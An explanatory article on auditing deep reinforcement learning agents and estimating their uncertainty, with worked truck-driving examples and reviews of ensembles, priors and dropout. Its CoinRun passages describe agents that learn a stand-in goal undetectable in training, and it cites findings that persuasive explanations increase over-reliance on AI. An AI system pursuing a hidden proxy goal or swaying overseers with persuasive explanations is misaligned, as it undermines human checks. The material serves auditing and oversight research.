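# Explaining and auditing deep reinforcement learning policies

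## What would it mean to check a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes its situation (the state), picks an action, and receives a number (the reward) that scores the immediate result. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Researchers have trained such policies for Atari games, Go, robotics, communication networks and finance (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

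An agent's rule is stored in its network's weights, a very long list of numbers, and people who rely on the agent can't read them to find out why it changed lanes or when it will fail. Some tools estimate how uncertain the agent is, and others try to explain what it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on explanation alone. Whether any of these tools works depends on which problems it has to catch and who is looking for them.

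### A truck behind a slow car

In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) trained an agent to drive a 16-metre truck and trailer along a simulated three-lane, one-way highway. Once a second, the agent observed the vehicles within 200 metres and chose one of ten actions, such as speeding up, changing lanes or braking hard. Its reward was higher the closer it drove to its top speed of 25 metres per second. It received a penalty of 1 for starting a lane change and 10 for a collision.

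A simpler, invented truck makes the basic quantities concrete. It is doing 20 metres per second behind a slow car, and the next lane has a gap that is about to close. Each second brings a reward equal to the truck's speed divided by its top speed, so 0.8 at the moment, and a lane change costs 1. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

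R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 every second forever adds up to 10, and a reward of 0.8 every second adds up to 8.

The Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the truck keeps its lane, it closes the gap and stays behind the car, so the Q-value is 8. If it overtakes, the reward is 1 − 1 = 0 in the first second and 1 in every later second (assuming it reaches top speed at once), which gives a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. If it brakes hard, it drops to 10 metres per second and needs about seven seconds to regain speed, so the Q-value is roughly 6. A policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value will therefore overtake.

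Real agents don't do this arithmetic but use a network to estimate the numbers from experience, so the same 9 could be based on ten thousand practised overtakes or on a guess. The 9 also doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of training data (epistemic uncertainty) and how much from chance variation in traffic (aleatoric uncertainty).

### Where the numbers come from

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN, which is one way to get Q-values. The network takes a state as input and outputs one Q-value per action. During training the agent mostly takes the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one, so that it also tries actions with low estimates. It stores every step in a memory, from which the training program draws random batches. For each step drawn, the program computes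 a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. It then adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the target and the network's estimate. Suppose the truck pulls out, earns 0, and the network's estimate for the best next action is 9.5. The target is 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55, so the estimate of 9 moves down a little. The target depends partly on the network's own estimates, which makes training unstable. Later versions therefore compute targets from a copy of the weights that stays frozen for a fixed number of steps, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) describes.

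Actor-critic methods have two parts. The actor is the policy, which outputs a probability for each action, and the critic estimates V(s), the return to expect from a state under the current policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, proximal policy optimization (PPO). The agent runs for a while, and the program then calculates each action's advantage, which is how much better things went than the critic predicted. If the critic put the truck's situation at 8.5 and overtaking led to 9, the advantage is +0.5 and training makes overtaking more likely. PPO limits how far one round of updates can go. With the usual setting of 0.2, the incentive to raise a probability of 0.5 ends at 0.6, which is 1.2 times the old value. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best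 result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it. After training, only the actor chooses actions, so a person who inspects the critic is looking at a different output from the one that determines what the agent does.

Both designs produce an action for any input. A DQN has one output for each valid action, between 4 and 18 in the Atari games that Mnih and colleagues used, and one of these outputs is always the highest. An actor's probabilities add up to 1 whether the input shows a motorway or random noise. Neither design has an output for unfamiliar inputs unless an engineer adds one. Hoel and colleagues give the example of an agent that has only driven on a one-way highway and then meets oncoming traffic. It will still pick an action, without any warning. They also give less unusual examples, such as a speeding driver or a queue of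 stationary cars after an accident.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed a fault that is harder to spot than driving into oncoming traffic, because the agent still looks competent. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, and nothing else earns a reward. They trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall.

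After the agent learned to finish the levels reliably, the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Its designers wanted it to get the coin, but it had apparently learned to go right.

The training score could not have revealed this, because both goals earn the same return on every level where the coin sits at the right-hand end, including fresh levels from the same generator. The 100,000 levels varied a great deal, but the coin's position relative to the end of the level never changed. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals may be impossible to distinguish by behaviour in training and yet differ outside it.

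Adding a few levels that separate the true goal from its stand-in doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn the true goal, either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove a simple version of this problem. They assume that returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the separating levels make up a share of training no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere can still meet that standard. With one such level in a thousand, ignoring the coin lowers average return by at most 0.001, which is easy to miss in noisy results. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible, and in Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly.

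Even a score from the altered levels is hard to interpret without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the training and found that the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent, included to measure how often an agent gets the coin without seeking it, got it in 55.50%. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could plausibly account for the difference, so the higher score doesn't show that the agent had even partly learned to seek the coin.

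Langosco and colleagues tried to find out what the agent had learned, which amounted to a small audit. They compared the critic's values on 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference, and the critic gave high values to the end of the level. Next they made the wall at the end permeable. The critic's value peaked just before the wall, so an agent that acted on the critic's values would have stopped there, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. They also drew saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture that most affect an output, here the critic's value. The maps showed the wall as more important than the coin, but could not rule out that the coin mattered somewhat. Changing the game did far more than the maps to establish which goal the actor was following.

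Failures of this sort are called goal misgeneralisation, and Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguish them from simple loss of skill. They studied an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed faithfully and received more negative reward than it would have by getting stuck, even though it could observe that reward.

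More recent work suggests that auditors can narrow their search for such faults. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to seek objects of a certain shape and colour, then put each in 276 environments holding pairs of objects it had not been trained to choose between. For about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often. Goals from an early stage of training also persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else. Auditors therefore have reason to ask for an agent's training history, though it does not give a universal rule for predicting the agent's choices. These agents' choices depended more on shape than colour, whereas a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line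 89% of the time.

Changing how an agent is trained can also reduce the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues let an adversary choose the training levels, picking those where the agent's return falls furthest short of the best possible. Their guarantee covers an idealised version of this method. In their tests, existing methods misgeneralised less than standard training but sometimes still did, so somebody still has to check the trained policy.

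### Developer, auditor, operator

*Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) argues that asking whether a system is interpretable makes little sense without saying to whom. What it means to check a policy also depends on who is checking it, because different people have different decisions to make.

A developer has to decide whether to change the reward, the training levels, or the network. Developers usually have days or weeks to do this, access to the weights, and the means to retrain. One CoinRun run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, so a developer who suspected that the coin's placement was the problem could move some of the coins, retrain, and see the result within a couple of days.

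An auditor decides whether the policy may be used and within what limits, or works out what went wrong after an accident. This work can also take days or weeks, but the auditor did not build the agent and may be unable to retrain it. The auditor needs to know how the truck behaves across the situations it will meet, including those nobody thought to simulate, so a good explanation of one overtake is of little use.

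The operator has to decide immediately whether to accept or override a particular action. In the simulation of Hoel and colleagues, the agent chose an action every second, but a lane change took four seconds and could not be called off once it had begun, so anyone supervising such a truck would have to object before the lane change started. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) includes among the constraints on an explanation the time available to provide it and how much difficulty the person can handle in that time.

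Other papers use different categories. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) distinguishes model builders, breakers and consumers. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) groups pre-release checks and fault investigations as "debugging", and contrasts them with "teaming", where people work alongside the agent or oversee it. This grouping makes sense for designing experiments, but repairing an agent and approving it are different decisions, and a tool may help with one and not the other. Operators also received the least attention in practice, at least in 2019. The organisations interviewed for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) mostly used explanations of individual predictions to help their own engineers check models before release, and seldom showed the explanations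 to end users.

### Faithful, calibrated, useful

If a vendor offers a tool that draws a heat map over the agent's view or prints a confidence score next to each action, an auditor can ask three separate things of it.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the network computes. The usual test, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, is to remove whatever the explanation marks as important and see whether the agent's performance drops substantially. Removing the parts it marks as unimportant should change little. A heat map that highlighted the coin in CoinRun would have looked reasonable but misled everyone about where the agent was going. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), writing about language models that explain their own answers, warns that a convincing explanation can be unfaithful and that a faithful one can accompany a wrong answer. An explanation that accurately described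 the CoinRun agent's goal as "go right" would be faithful, and very useful to a developer because the goal is wrong.

Any tool that states a probability or a range can be checked for calibration. If the truck's display gives 90% confidence that the return from overtaking will fall between 7 and 10, then about 90 of every 100 such overtakes should end up in that range. The result depends on which overtakes one counts. Likewise, a critic could predict returns perfectly on levels with the coin at the end but badly on levels where the coin has been moved. Calibration also doesn't reveal reasons, so a display can give accurate probabilities without showing a developer what to fix.

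One way to check an explanation is to test whether it improves a person's decisions. Gyevnar and Towers complain that researchers often skip this test, or ask people only whether they found an explanation clear or satisfying. They want researchers to test what people can do with an explanation, such as predict the agent's next action or pick its goal from a list. An auditor of a CoinRun agent also has to identify the agent's goal. Gyevnar and Towers suggest timing the answers too, but warn that the times are very noisy.

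Experiments with other kinds of AI advice show why the question needs its own test. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. Their decisions improved somewhat overall, but they did not get better at catching errors, which is what an operator is there to do. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no meaningful gain in average accuracy. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, and fewer people beat the AI's accuracy when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw the prediction alone.

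## How can an agent's uncertainty be estimated during training?

A DQN's Q-values and a PPO actor's probabilities don't show how much training data they are based on, so a developer who wants an uncertainty estimate has to add something to the training. Researchers designed most of the methods below for exploration, to identify actions the program has little data on so that the agent can try them. An operator can use the same estimates as warnings, but a method that works well for exploration won't necessarily provide good warnings.

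### Two kinds of uncertainty in one coin

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses a coin of unknown bias to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the coin's bias is epistemic and shrinks as flips accumulate. After many flips, split equally between heads and tails, the uncertainty about the next flip is almost all aleatoric, and more flips won't remove it.

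Let p be the probability that a coin lands heads, and suppose that every value of p is equally likely at the start. After one head and one tail, p has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. After 50 heads and 50 tails, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0.05. But if heads scores 1 and tails scores 0, the next flip has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases.

A standard identity splits the total variance of an outcome y into two parts:

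Var(y) = E[Var(y | θ)] + Var(E[y | θ])

Here θ is whatever more data could reveal, which for the coin is p. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the average noise that would remain if θ were known. The second is the epistemic part, which measures how much the expected outcome differs between plausible values of θ. After one head and one tail, the sum is 0.25 = 0.20 + 0.05. After 50 of each, it is 0.25 = 0.2476 + 0.0024. The total is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show that the last 98 flips reduced the epistemic part. *EUBRL* (2025), which describes an exploration method, rearranges this identity to express epistemic uncertainty as the total minus the average aleatoric part. It also gives a version with entropy in place of variance.

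For the truck, y is the return from overtaking and θ is everything the agent could still learn about traffic.

### What action probabilities and return distributions measure

An actor's probabilities don't reliably measure its confidence. Suppose the truck is in the middle lane behind a slow car, with identical gaps to its left and right. An actor that has learned everything relevant may give each lane change 50% because both are equally good. More data would not change these probabilities, and the traffic may be perfectly predictable.

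A policy can also give a high probability to an action whose outcome is uncertain. Suppose overtaking brings a return of 18 or 2 with equal probability, depending on other drivers, while staying in lane always brings 8. Overtaking averages 10, so training pushes the probability of choosing it towards 100%. In unfamiliar states, the policy's probabilities can be misleading. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that PPO policies built from a standard type of network provably give overconfident outputs for extreme inputs.

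Distributional reinforcement learning comes closer. Instead of a single expected return, the network learns the whole distribution of returns Z(s, a), using the rule

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′)

where the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. For the risky overtake, a well-trained network of this kind would output two peaks, at 2 and 18. That is useful information about risk. But the peaks would still be there after ten million overtakes, because they describe the traffic and not the agent's ignorance of it. In the coin example of Osband and colleagues, the posterior narrows around 0.5 as flips accumulate, while the distributional estimate moves towards the outcomes themselves, 0 and 1.

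Some of the spread in returns can come from the agent itself. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) considers deterministic environments, where returns still vary if the policy picks its actions at random. A wide return distribution could therefore reflect randomness in the environment or in the policy. In a state unlike those seen in training, the network still outputs a distribution, which may be narrow and wrong.

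Confusing epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty causes practical problems. Many agents replay the steps from memory that produced the largest prediction errors, because these are assumed to offer the most to learn. But a step with a random reward keeps producing large errors however often it is replayed. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, chose steps by epistemic uncertainty instead and beat a distributional baseline on Atari games. Aleatoric estimates are useful too. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, uses the one-step noise in the targets to make a critic more cautious, and argues that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong signal for caution during training because the agent should visit unfamiliar states to learn about them. An operator running the agent on a public road would instead want it to be cautious in unfamiliar states.

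### The posterior that nobody computes

A complete account of epistemic uncertainty would consider every setting of the network's weights and give each one a probability in the light of the data. This is the posterior over weights, and Bayes' rule defines it:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

Now θ is the full list of weights and D is the training data. The prior p(θ) is the probability of those weights before any data, and p(D | θ) is the probability of the data given those weights. To find the epistemic uncertainty of a Q-value, one would calculate Q(s, a) under every setting of the weights and measure how much it varies, counting settings with higher posterior probability more heavily.

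The integral can't be computed exactly for a network of practical interest, because it covers every possible setting of the weights and no formula gives the answer directly. Even if each weight could take only ten values, a network with a million weights would have 10 to the power of a million settings. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, call the true posterior over Q-values intractable for all but very small problems. Practical methods therefore use a few samples or an estimate of the variance.

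### Bootstrapped ensembles

The most common substitute is to train several networks on the same task and see where they disagree. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, based their version on the statistical bootstrap, in which an analyst repeats an estimate on many resampled copies of one dataset and treats the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. (Reinforcement learning researchers also say "bootstrapping" when a network's targets depend on its own estimates, which is a different thing.)

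One method uses a network with a shared body and K separate output layers, or heads, each with its own Q-values. Every head starts from different random weights. For each new experience, the program draws a 0 or 1 for each head to decide whether that head will train on it, and stores these flags with the data. Each head then learns from its own targets. At the start of each episode, the program picks one head at random, and the agent follows that head's best actions until the episode ends. If a head's Q-values are too high for an unexplored route, the agent will therefore follow that route to its end, which it would rarely do by taking random single actions.

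On 49 Atari games, this agent with ten heads reached human-level scores about 30% faster on average than an ordinary DQN, although its best scores were roughly the same. The heads did just as well without the flags, when all of them trained on all the data. The researchers attribute the remaining diversity to the random starting weights and the separate targets, but warn that starting weights alone won't keep the heads diverse in every situation.

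Suppose the truck has an ensemble of five members, each of which separately estimates the value of overtaking. The table shows their estimates in a familiar state and an unfamiliar one.

| State | Members' Q-values for overtaking | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 9.1, 8.9, 9.0, 9.2, 8.8 | 9.0 | 0.14 | 0.016 |
| Strange | 12, 5, 9, 14, 5 | 9.0 | 3.63 | 0.40 |

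An agent that used only the means would treat the two states alike, but the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 25 times larger in the strange state. Hoel and colleagues used this ratio for their simulated truck. Dividing by the mean makes the ratio independent of the scale of the rewards.

Adding a constant to every reward changes the coefficient of variation. If the truck earned an extra 1 every second, whatever it did, all the Q-values would rise by 10 and the best action would stay the same, but the coefficient in the strange state would fall from 0.40 to 0.19. The coefficient also becomes huge when the mean is near zero. A threshold that works for one reward function may therefore not work for another.

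The members can also estimate aleatoric uncertainty. In Charpentier and colleagues' version, each member outputs a mean and a variance for the return. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. If every member predicted a variance of 4 for the return from overtaking, the total variance would be 4 + 0.02 in the familiar state and 4 + 13.2 in the strange one.

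An ensemble of five networks gives only a rough measurement of uncertainty. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives how much the variance estimated from a small ensemble scatters around its true value, assuming infinitely wide networks to make the mathematics solvable. With five members, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 71% of the true variance. Adding members reduces this scatter, but five separate networks already need five times as much computation to train and five times as much storage as one.

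### Randomised prior functions

Ensembles can miss uncertainty when an agent has never received a reward. Every member may then learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. The members agree because nothing in the data makes their predictions differ, but a display would show this agreement as confidence.

In 2018, Osband and colleagues proposed adding a random function to each member:

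Q_k = f_k + βp_k

Here f_k is the network that learns, and p_k is a second network with fixed random weights. The number β scales p_k, and β = 0 gives the ordinary ensemble. Training adjusts f_k so that the sum fits the data.

Suppose two members have β = 1 and the data support a value of 9 in a familiar state. If p₁ outputs 2 there and p₂ outputs −1, then f₁ learns to output 7 and f₂ learns to output 10, so both sums are 9. In an unfamiliar state, p₁ might output −3 and p₂ might output 4. Because f₁ and f₂ haven't been trained to offset these outputs, the two sums will usually differ. The difference shrinks as the agent gathers experience in that state.

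Osband and colleagues prove that, for linear models with normally distributed noise, a version of this procedure that adds noise to the training data and penalises large weights in f_k draws exact samples from the posterior. They call this proof a sanity check, and it doesn't extend to deep networks. In one of their experiments, the agent descends a grid of N rows, moving left or right at each step, and finds the only worthwhile reward if it goes right every time. Each step to the right carries a small penalty, so the rewards the agent sees before then steer it away from the goal. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes, which is more than a billion billion for the largest grid (N = 60). With 20 members, only the ensemble with prior functions kept solving the larger grids. It was also the only method to earn any positive reward on a harder version of a pole-balancing task.

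### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout takes less computation than methods that train several networks, because it needs only one. It switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training update, which stops the units from relying too heavily on one another. Normally all the units are on again after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off at random when the network makes predictions. The program runs the same state through the network K times, gets K different Q-values for each action, and takes their variance as the epistemic uncertainty. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani, who introduced the method, showed that it can be read as an approximation to the posterior.

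Osband and colleagues object that the spread of a dropout network's predictions doesn't depend on the amount of data. Training with dropout minimises an average error, which doesn't change if every data point is copied a thousand times. A network trained on one head and one tail therefore ends up with the same spread as one trained on a hundred of each. The standard deviation of the posterior for the probability of heads, by contrast, falls from 0.22 to 0.035.

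They admit that the proof is somewhat contrived, since real data don't arrive as exact copies. The dropout rate can also be adjusted, and later work learns it from the data, though without guaranteeing how fast the estimate improves. Still, the objection matters for anyone who wants to know whether an agent has had enough practice. In 2016, Osband and colleagues had already failed to get useful uncertainty estimates from dropout in a small test on noisy data. Özalp uses dropout in both actor and critic, but only to steady the training, and says explicitly that it isn't meant to model epistemic uncertainty.

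### Targets that are themselves uncertain

All of these methods came from supervised learning or have close relatives there. In supervised learning, a network learns from examples with fixed correct answers, whereas a DQN's targets include its own estimate of the next state's value. Moerland and colleagues point out that repeated visits to a state shouldn't produce certainty about its value while the value of what follows is still uncertain. For example, the truck can pass the same slip road ten thousand times, and its estimate of the road's value can still be very uncertain if the road leads to a junction where the truck has hardly ever driven.

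A common way of training loses this uncertainty. Suppose the next state's value is a random quantity Y with mean m and variance v, and the network learns a distribution X for the current state, with mean μ and variance σ². If training treats X and Y as independent and minimises the squared gap between them, the average error is

E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − m)² + σ² + v

The error is smallest when μ = m and σ² = 0. The network then learns the mean but none of the uncertainty, even if the current state leads straight to the next one and should be exactly as uncertain. Osband and colleagues show that this happens even with a perfect method for estimating the uncertainty of Y.

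An ensemble avoids the problem if each member learns from its own targets. Suppose the truck is one second away from the strange state and earns a reward of 0.8, and every member rates overtaking as the best action in the strange state. Each member's target is 0.8 plus 0.9 times its own value for overtaking, which gives 11.6, 5.3, 8.9, 13.4 and 5.3. The standard deviation of these targets is 3.27, nine tenths of that in the strange state, so the members disagree almost as much about the approach.

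Many algorithms instead give all members a shared target. The target is usually set low, using the smallest estimate or the mean minus one standard deviation, because critics tend to overestimate. In the example, all five members would get a target of 0.8 + 0.9 × (9 − 3.63), or about 5.6. Uncertainty about the strange state therefore lowers the estimated value of approaching it. But the members will converge on 5.6, so their disagreement will no longer indicate uncertainty about later states.

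Sharing targets among the members of an ensemble can also turn a penalty for uncertainty into a reward. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, studied agents that learn from a fixed dataset and can't try anything new, so caution about unfamiliar actions matters a great deal. They derived the final estimates for infinitely wide networks. With separate targets, training first combines each member's errors across time steps and then takes the standard deviation, which can't be negative. With shared targets, it takes the standard deviations first and then adds them with weights, some of which can be negative. For example, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and weights of 1 and −0.8, the penalty is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which rewards uncertainty.

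They then ran 1,000 small random simulations, discarded those in which the estimates might have diverged, and found such a reward in 221. On difficult maze tasks, their method with separate networks and separate targets beat the best earlier methods by a wide margin. Ensembles that save compute by sharing parts of their networks didn't match it on these tasks.

*Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) notes that shared targets do better on standard simulated-robot tasks, and attributes their failure on the mazes to too much pessimism rather than too little. These experiments measured how well agents performed, which is a poor guide to whether an ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty. An auditor who receives an ensemble should ask how its targets were computed before treating its disagreement as uncertainty.

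### The uncertainty Bellman equation

It is also possible to carry the variance back through time directly. Q-values satisfy a Bellman equation, which says that a state's value is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived a similar rule for uncertainty:

u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + E[u(s′, a′)]

The local uncertainty ν(s, a) covers what the agent has yet to learn about the reward and next state for this one action. The second term is the average uncertainty of what follows. With discounting, this term is multiplied by γ², because scaling a value by γ scales its variance by γ². If the strange state has a variance of 13.2 and the truck is certain to reach it in one second, that state adds 0.81 × 13.2 = 10.7 to the current variance. This gives a standard deviation of 3.27, the same as for the ensemble with separate targets.

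The rule adds variances because adding standard deviations overstates the uncertainty of a total when the rewards are independent. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that leads to a single uncertain reward with one that leads to a chain of ten smaller, independent rewards whose total is equally uncertain. Adding the ten standard deviations makes the chain look about 3.2 times as uncertain as the single reward. An agent that explores on this basis would have to try the chain ten times as often before the two exploration bonuses were equal. Replacing a DQN's random exploration with exploration based on the rule improved its performance in 51 of 57 Atari games.

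The solution of the equation is an upper bound on the posterior variance, and it can be a loose one. In *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) found a local term that gives the posterior variance exactly. Earlier bounds were too high because they ignored part of the ordinary randomness in the environment and the policy. In a small example with four possible versions of the environment, the tightest earlier bound on the starting state's variance was 21.3, while the true variance was 15.7. That bound equals the true variance when both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

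The proofs require that the agent never returns to a state within an episode, which is easy to ensure by treating the same state at different time steps as different states. The exact result also requires that learning what happens in one state gives no information about any other, which holds for a table with one entry per state. Neural networks are useful because they generalise between states, so for deep agents the equation is a well-motivated approximation.

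### Is the spread of an ensemble a posterior?

Statisticians have long been uneasy about ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on climate forecasting, argues that each member settles on one good solution, so even an infinite number of members wouldn't reproduce the true posterior. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) adds that the computation required grows with the number of members and concludes that the method doesn't scale.

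A common answer is to use an ensemble of networks. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) reports that networks with different starting weights end up at distinct solutions, whereas many formally Bayesian methods explore the neighbourhood of only one. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* reports that ensembles beat a widely used Bayesian approximation, and that ensembles with theoretical guarantees do no better than plain ones. But the 2026 survey notes that common measures overstate the gains unless researchers control for calibration.

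*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) shows that ensembles perform exact Bayesian averaging with a prior learned from the data. That prior puts all its weight on a few isolated points, one for each solution. The result offers an auditor little reassurance about uncertainty estimates where data are missing, because a prior learned from the training data gives the members no separate reason to differ there.

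Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, question what the spread measures. They studied simplified networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly, and showed that the variance among the members measures how far their predictions tend to be from those of an infinitely large model trained on the same data. If this holds for the five members, they disagree about the strange state because they are too small, and a developer who responded to the coefficient of 0.40 by collecting more data might be solving the wrong problem. The proof covers models in which only the last layer learns, from fixed answers, so it doesn't directly apply to a DQN.

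The result also depends on assumptions about the networks. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that if the internal features follow a normal distribution, as many theorists assume, the variance does behave like a conventional measure of uncertainty.

Zanger and colleagues studied random network distillation, in which one network learns to imitate the outputs of a second, random network on the training data. Its error is larger on unfamiliar inputs, so the error indicates novelty. For infinitely wide networks, they prove that the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble, up to a constant factor that depends on the convention. If the random network is specially constructed, the errors match a Bayesian posterior exactly, which an ordinary ensemble in this limit does not.

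Because random network distillation doesn't use rewards, this equivalence implies that an ensemble's variance in this limit depends only on which situations the training data contain, not on what happened in them. Two unfamiliar junctions could get the same score even if one resembles an ordinary road and the other is a trap. Real networks have finite width and learn their own features, so the equivalence is only approximate in practice.

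An uncertainty estimate doesn't have to be a posterior to work as an alarm. Only tests such as the driving experiments of Hoel and colleagues can show whether it will rise before a crash.

### What deep epistemic value functions change

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (September 2026), Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues investigated the practical reasons why value estimates with built-in uncertainty behave so unevenly. They found faults in the prior functions and in how training passes uncertainty back through time, and proposed a method, DEVOTE, that changes both.

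In the first experiment, which fitted a curve to data in separate clusters, both a plain ensemble and an ensemble with standard random priors became confident in the gaps between clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The standard random networks were nearly straight lines over this range. If a network learns to cancel a straight line at both ends of a gap, it will probably cancel it in the middle too, leaving no disagreement among the ensemble's members. DEVOTE instead uses random wave-like functions, with a setting called the length scale that controls how quickly they vary.

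One test on eight standard datasets measured how often each method gave a badly predicted, unfamiliar point a higher uncertainty than a familiar one, where guessing would score 0.5. The plain ensemble scored 0.734, the ensemble with standard priors 0.749, and the best wave-like version 0.844. But the plain ensemble had the highest average correlation between uncertainty and the size of the prediction error, at 0.304 against 0.176 for the wave-like version. A method can therefore be better at spotting unfamiliar inputs and worse at ranking how wrong its predictions are, so a buyer would need to know which of these a vendor had tested.

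The second fault is that random priors contaminate the rewards. In Q_k = f_k + p_k, the learning part f_k has to fit an effective reward of

r + γp_k(s′, a′) − p_k(s, a)

If the truck earns 0.8 and the prior happens to be 2 now and −3 a second later (−2.7 after discounting), f_k trains on 0.8 − 2.7 − 2 = −3.9. Every step adds this kind of noise, and training passes it back to earlier states. DEVOTE uses three networks. One learns the ordinary value from the rewards alone, another learns to cancel the prior in visited states, and the third passes whatever remains of the prior back to earlier states.

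To test this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a partly trained policy for a pole-balancing task and trained only the critics. With the divided version, the uncertainty estimates identified rarely visited states better and followed errors in the value estimates more closely. On a simulated running robot, these improvements appeared only when the length scale was large enough. Both versions still predicted values badly in some rarely visited states.

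DEVOTE explored more consistently than competing methods, and it also explains some of the earlier success of standard priors. On a grid task like those Osband and colleagues used in 2018, each state has its own input, so almost any random function works as a novelty signal, and the new priors made less difference.

For exploration, the final algorithm adds up the absolute values of the uncancelled remainders, because this worked better than keeping their signs. Its score therefore measures how much novelty the agent can reach and no longer corresponds to the standard deviation of a Q-value. The researchers chose the length scale separately for each environment. They tested agents that receive measurements such as positions and speeds, not camera images, and they do not guarantee that the score is calibrated.

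## Can calibrated uncertainty be added to a trained policy?

An auditor often receives a finished network and lacks the budget or permission to train four more like it. Some methods estimate uncertainty from the existing network's internal features, which are the numbers a hidden layer computes from each input. These methods leave the network's actions unchanged, but they need a sample of the training data, so an auditor should ask for one along with the weights.

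### A posterior for the last layer

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior over weights, which nobody can compute exactly, with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights θ̂:

p(θ | D) ≈ N(θ̂, Σ), with Σ = (∇²L(θ̂))⁻¹

Here L is the training loss, and its curvature ∇²L measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ̂. A weight has a small variance when changing it raises the loss sharply, because only a narrow range of values fits the data well, and a large variance when many values fit about equally well.

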